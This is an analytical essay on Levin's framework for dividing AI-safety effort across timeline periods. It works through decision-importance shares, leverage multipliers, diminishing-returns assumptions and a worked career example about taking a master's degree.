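Levin expects the decisions that shape AI's effects to be spread over the years before and after milestones such as the automation of AI research. People have probably made some of them already. Others will come shortly before or after somebody builds an AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives that, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, protect or expand civilisation.

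A period's decision importance is its share of the total stakes across all these choices. Levin takes his figures from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed something like 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent after 2036.

Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research about a 28 per cent chance of happening before 2029, but gives decisions made in that period only about 15 per cent of the total importance. The two figures are compatible, since automation in 2028 would leave a lot to decide in the 2030s. If early dates are weighted at 28 per cent, giving them over half the effort requires work on them to have more than 2.6 times the leverage of work elsewhere. At 15 per cent, it requires more than 5.7 times.

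Nobody can properly check the 15 per cent figure, even afterwards, because people will disagree about which decisions mattered most. The figure is also a share of decisions rather than of possible worlds. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, many of the choices that follow will fall in 2029 or later. Work that prepares for those choices helps in a short-timeline world but doesn't count as work on pre-2029 decisions.

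### Levin's multipliers

Levin gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third of it.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Greenblatt favours short timelines for most people, and 44 per cent is less than half. But if "short" means within five years of his comment, or by about March 2031, it also includes a little over half of the second period, which raises the share to 57 per cent.

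The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He says they are quite possibly totally wrong, but thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. The survey is also two years old, so if its respondents had the years up to 2029 in mind, they were thinking of four or five years of work, while a funder now has little more than two.

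Other multipliers give very different targets from the same decision importance:

| Multipliers, earliest period first | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1/2, 1, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% |

The three invented forecasters from the discussion of leverage suggest who might hold each view. For the optimist, who thinks AI takeover fairly unlikely, a little more effort improves the chance of success about 1.9 times as much in short-timeline worlds as in medium-timeline ones, and 0.4 times as much in long-timeline ones, which is close to the second row. The moderate's figures are both about 0.8, which is close to applying no multipliers, and the pessimist's are 0.4 and 1.9, close to the last row. So even the optimist needs another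 reason, such as familiar companies and methods, to reach Levin's multiplier of 3.

The last row could also suit work on better futures, for which Forethought tentatively favours later dates. A field that applied Levin's weights to four-fifths of its effort and the last row's weights to the rest would give 36 per cent of its effort to decisions before 2029. An equal split would give them 25 per cent.

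The early share also depends on the starting forecast. Someone who rejects decision importance and applies Levin's multipliers to arrival dates gets 60 per cent with Kokotajlo's January forecast and 36 per cent with Ord's.

### Whether the percentages are shares of effort

Levin's percentages are the best shares of effort only if each doubling of effort on a period adds a fixed amount of good, proportional to that period's weight. Cotton-Barratt argues that this is roughly true of whole fields. If a field has about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and hard problems are no more valuable to solve than easy ones, each doubling of resources solves a similar number of additional problems. He calls this a large-scale average, so it may suit AI safety as a whole but is weak evidence about a single institute.

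If the value of extra effort falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of effort, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, and Levin's 44/24/19/13 becomes 63/19/12/6. If it falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of effort, the shares become 34/25/23/18. If it does not fall at all, all effort should go to the period with the largest weight, which is the earliest with Levin's multipliers and the latest without them.

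The answer can depend on how the years are divided into periods. Under the square-root rule, merging 2029–2032 and 2033–2036 into one period lowers the best share for pre-2029 decisions from 63 to 48 per cent, though nothing about the world has changed. Under the assumption about doublings, the share stays at 44 per cent, which is one reason to prefer that assumption for a rough calculation.

Levin's two reasons for a higher early multiplier are neglect and tractability (how easy it is to make progress), so it is easy to count neglect twice. A funder who has raised the multiplier because others will work on later decisions should not raise the early share again for the same reason.

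Suppose that Levin's 3 is made up of 1.5 for tractability and 2 for neglect, and his 1/3 of 2/3 and 1/2. Without the neglect factors, the weights are 22.5, 25, 20 and 26.7, and pre-2029 decisions should get 24 per cent of all effort, present and future. If the field has 100 units to spend before 2029, the number it should devote to pre-2029 decisions depends on how much replaceable work other people will do later:

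| Units that others will add to later decisions | 24% of all effort | Best early share of the field's present 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24% |
| 84 | 44 | 44% |
| 300 | 96 | 96% |

In this example, Levin's 44 per cent is right if others will add 84 units. That figure already takes those units into account, so anyone who starts from it and moves more effort to early dates because of them would be counting them twice.

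In March 2025, Levin wrote in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short posts, that neglect is only a rough guide to tractability and that people should look directly at what extra resources would achieve. One reply used malaria as an example. The amount of money malaria already gets matters when comparing it with other broad causes, but an estimate of what one more batch of bed nets would achieve, given the nets that others provide, already accounts for neglect. Likewise, a funder who has estimated a grant's effect, including what other people would otherwise do, should leave neglect out of any multiplier applied to the grant.

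### A two-year master's degree

Levin applies his method to a student who could start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a master's degree and start in January 2029. The degree would make each year of work 40 per cent more valuable until the end of 2036. Otherwise, the student's yearly impact stays the same.

If we use only the median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, starting work immediately and getting the degree first are equally valuable. Starting immediately gives seven years of work, while getting the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also totals seven.

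Levin then replaces the median with a spread of arrival dates, and getting the degree comes out slightly ahead. But this result depends on the forecast. Under Ord's forecast, the expected work done before transformative AI is worth about 7.7 ordinary years without the degree and 8.1 with it. Under Kokotajlo's January forecast, it is worth about 5.0 without the degree and 4.8 with it.

Decision importance favours the degree more clearly than Levin's spread of arrival dates did, because the years after 2028 carry three times the weight of the years the student would miss. Levin's leverage figures then reverse the result:

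| How the years count | Job at once | Degree first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before a median date of end-2033 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1.4 × 5 = 7 | Tie |
| Decision importance | 15 + 45 = 60 | 1.4 × 45 = 63 | Degree 5% better |
| Importance with early leverage of 3 | 45 + 45 = 90 | 1.4 × 45 = 63 | Degree 30% worse |

If *L* is the ratio of leverage before 2029 to leverage in 2029–2036, the degree gives up 15*L* and gains 0.4 × 45, or 18, so it is the worse choice when *L* is above 1.2. If the other figures are right, someone who thinks early work has even a quarter more leverage should therefore take the job. With Levin's figure of 3 for *L*, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to break even.

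The threshold depends on these assumptions. If a fifth of the 15 per cent has already passed by January 2027, the threshold rises to 1.5. If the degree's advantage never faded and decisions after 2036 counted in full, the threshold would be about 2.3. In that case, the degree would still be the worse choice at a leverage of 3, but the better choice at 2.

Levin adds that a master's is a fairly flexible way to prepare for later dates, since it helps in almost any world that lasts beyond 2028. He is on a four-year leave from his own master's and will probably not go back.

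### How the field compares

With Levin's weights, the field is overconcentrated if more than 44 per cent of its effort goes to decisions before 2029. The threshold falls to 32 per cent with multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2, to 15 per cent with no multipliers, and to 6 per cent with the weights that favour late dates. A funder whose multipliers leave out the work other people will do later would need a higher threshold.

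These thresholds show only the direction of the error, and a field slightly above one of them loses very little. Under the assumption about doublings, dividing effort badly does as much damage as cutting total effort by some amount. The next table gives the size of that cut for four possible present shares, assuming the field divides the remaining effort optimally.

| Best share before 2029 | Present share 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
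|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (Levin) | 13% | under 1% | 5% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 2% | 15% | 42% |
| 15% | 1% | 14% | 35% | 62% |
| 6% | 8% | 27% | 49% | 73% |

Levin writes that he is not sure the field's distribution is especially far off from his weighted one. He does not estimate the present share going to early decisions, but on his weights the field would lose at most about 5 per cent of its effort at any share between 30 and 60 per cent, so he could be right over a wide range. Ord could also be right that the field misses good opportunities. If that share were 60 per cent, the next grant for later decisions would do about 1.9 times as much good as the next one for early decisions, even though the field as a whole had lost little.

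The available evidence on the present share is enough to test only the last row. Staff in evaluations and AI control, whose work mostly concerns present or near-future systems, make up about 10 per cent of the field's listed staff, which is already more than that row's 6 per cent. The results for the other rows depend on how the remaining staff are classified. The share of work with its main effect before 2029 could be well below or well above 44 per cent.

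A single funder should not split its own money in the target proportions, because the right split depends on what the rest of the field already funds. Suppose the field spends 100 units and a new donor brings 10. On Levin's weights, about 48 of the 110 should go to early decisions. If early decisions already get 60, the donor should give them nothing. If they get 40, the donor should give them about 8 of the 10. So an error in estimating current spending that would hardly matter to the field as a whole can move a donor from one extreme to the other.

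### Who should change course

Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. An engineer at an AI company can change how a model is tested this winter, while a sixteen-year-old can do little about decisions in 2028 but could be running a government office by 2045.

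People can do less good if each of them splits their time to match the field's target allocation than if they specialise. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer can do 10 units of good for early decisions or 4 for later ones, and a student can do 1 or 6. If both spend 44% of their time on early decisions and 56% on later ones, together they do 4.8 units for early decisions and 5.6 for later ones. If the engineer works only on early decisions and the student only on later ones, they do 10 and 6.

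A correction to the whole field should therefore start with the people who would lose least by changing. If the field is overconcentrated on early dates, the engineer should probably stay in the same job, while a student who dropped a doctorate to join a rushed project might return to the degree. Ord, who also wants individuals to specialise, told Wiblin that the mistake is to treat one date as certain while everyone else bets on the same date.

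### Common mistakes

*Proposal for “Timelines to what”*, Levin's summary of his article, gives three rules: use a distribution instead of a deadline, use decision importance instead of a capability threshold, and remember leverage. Even someone who follows all three can go wrong in other ways:

- Quoting the weighted share as a forecast. Levin's 44 per cent is not the chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2029.
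- Combining figures with different cut-offs. A multiplier that somebody estimated for arrival "within five years" does not belong with a probability for arrival before 2029.
- Choosing one set of multipliers because it looks most likely. Someone who finds all four sets in the sensitivity table equally believable should average the multipliers, which gives an early share of about 23 per cent.
- Keeping an old target. If 2028 ends and the later decisions are still to come, the remaining importance of 25, 20 and 40 becomes 29, 24 and 47 per cent, and the funder needs new multipliers, because 2029 will then be the near future.
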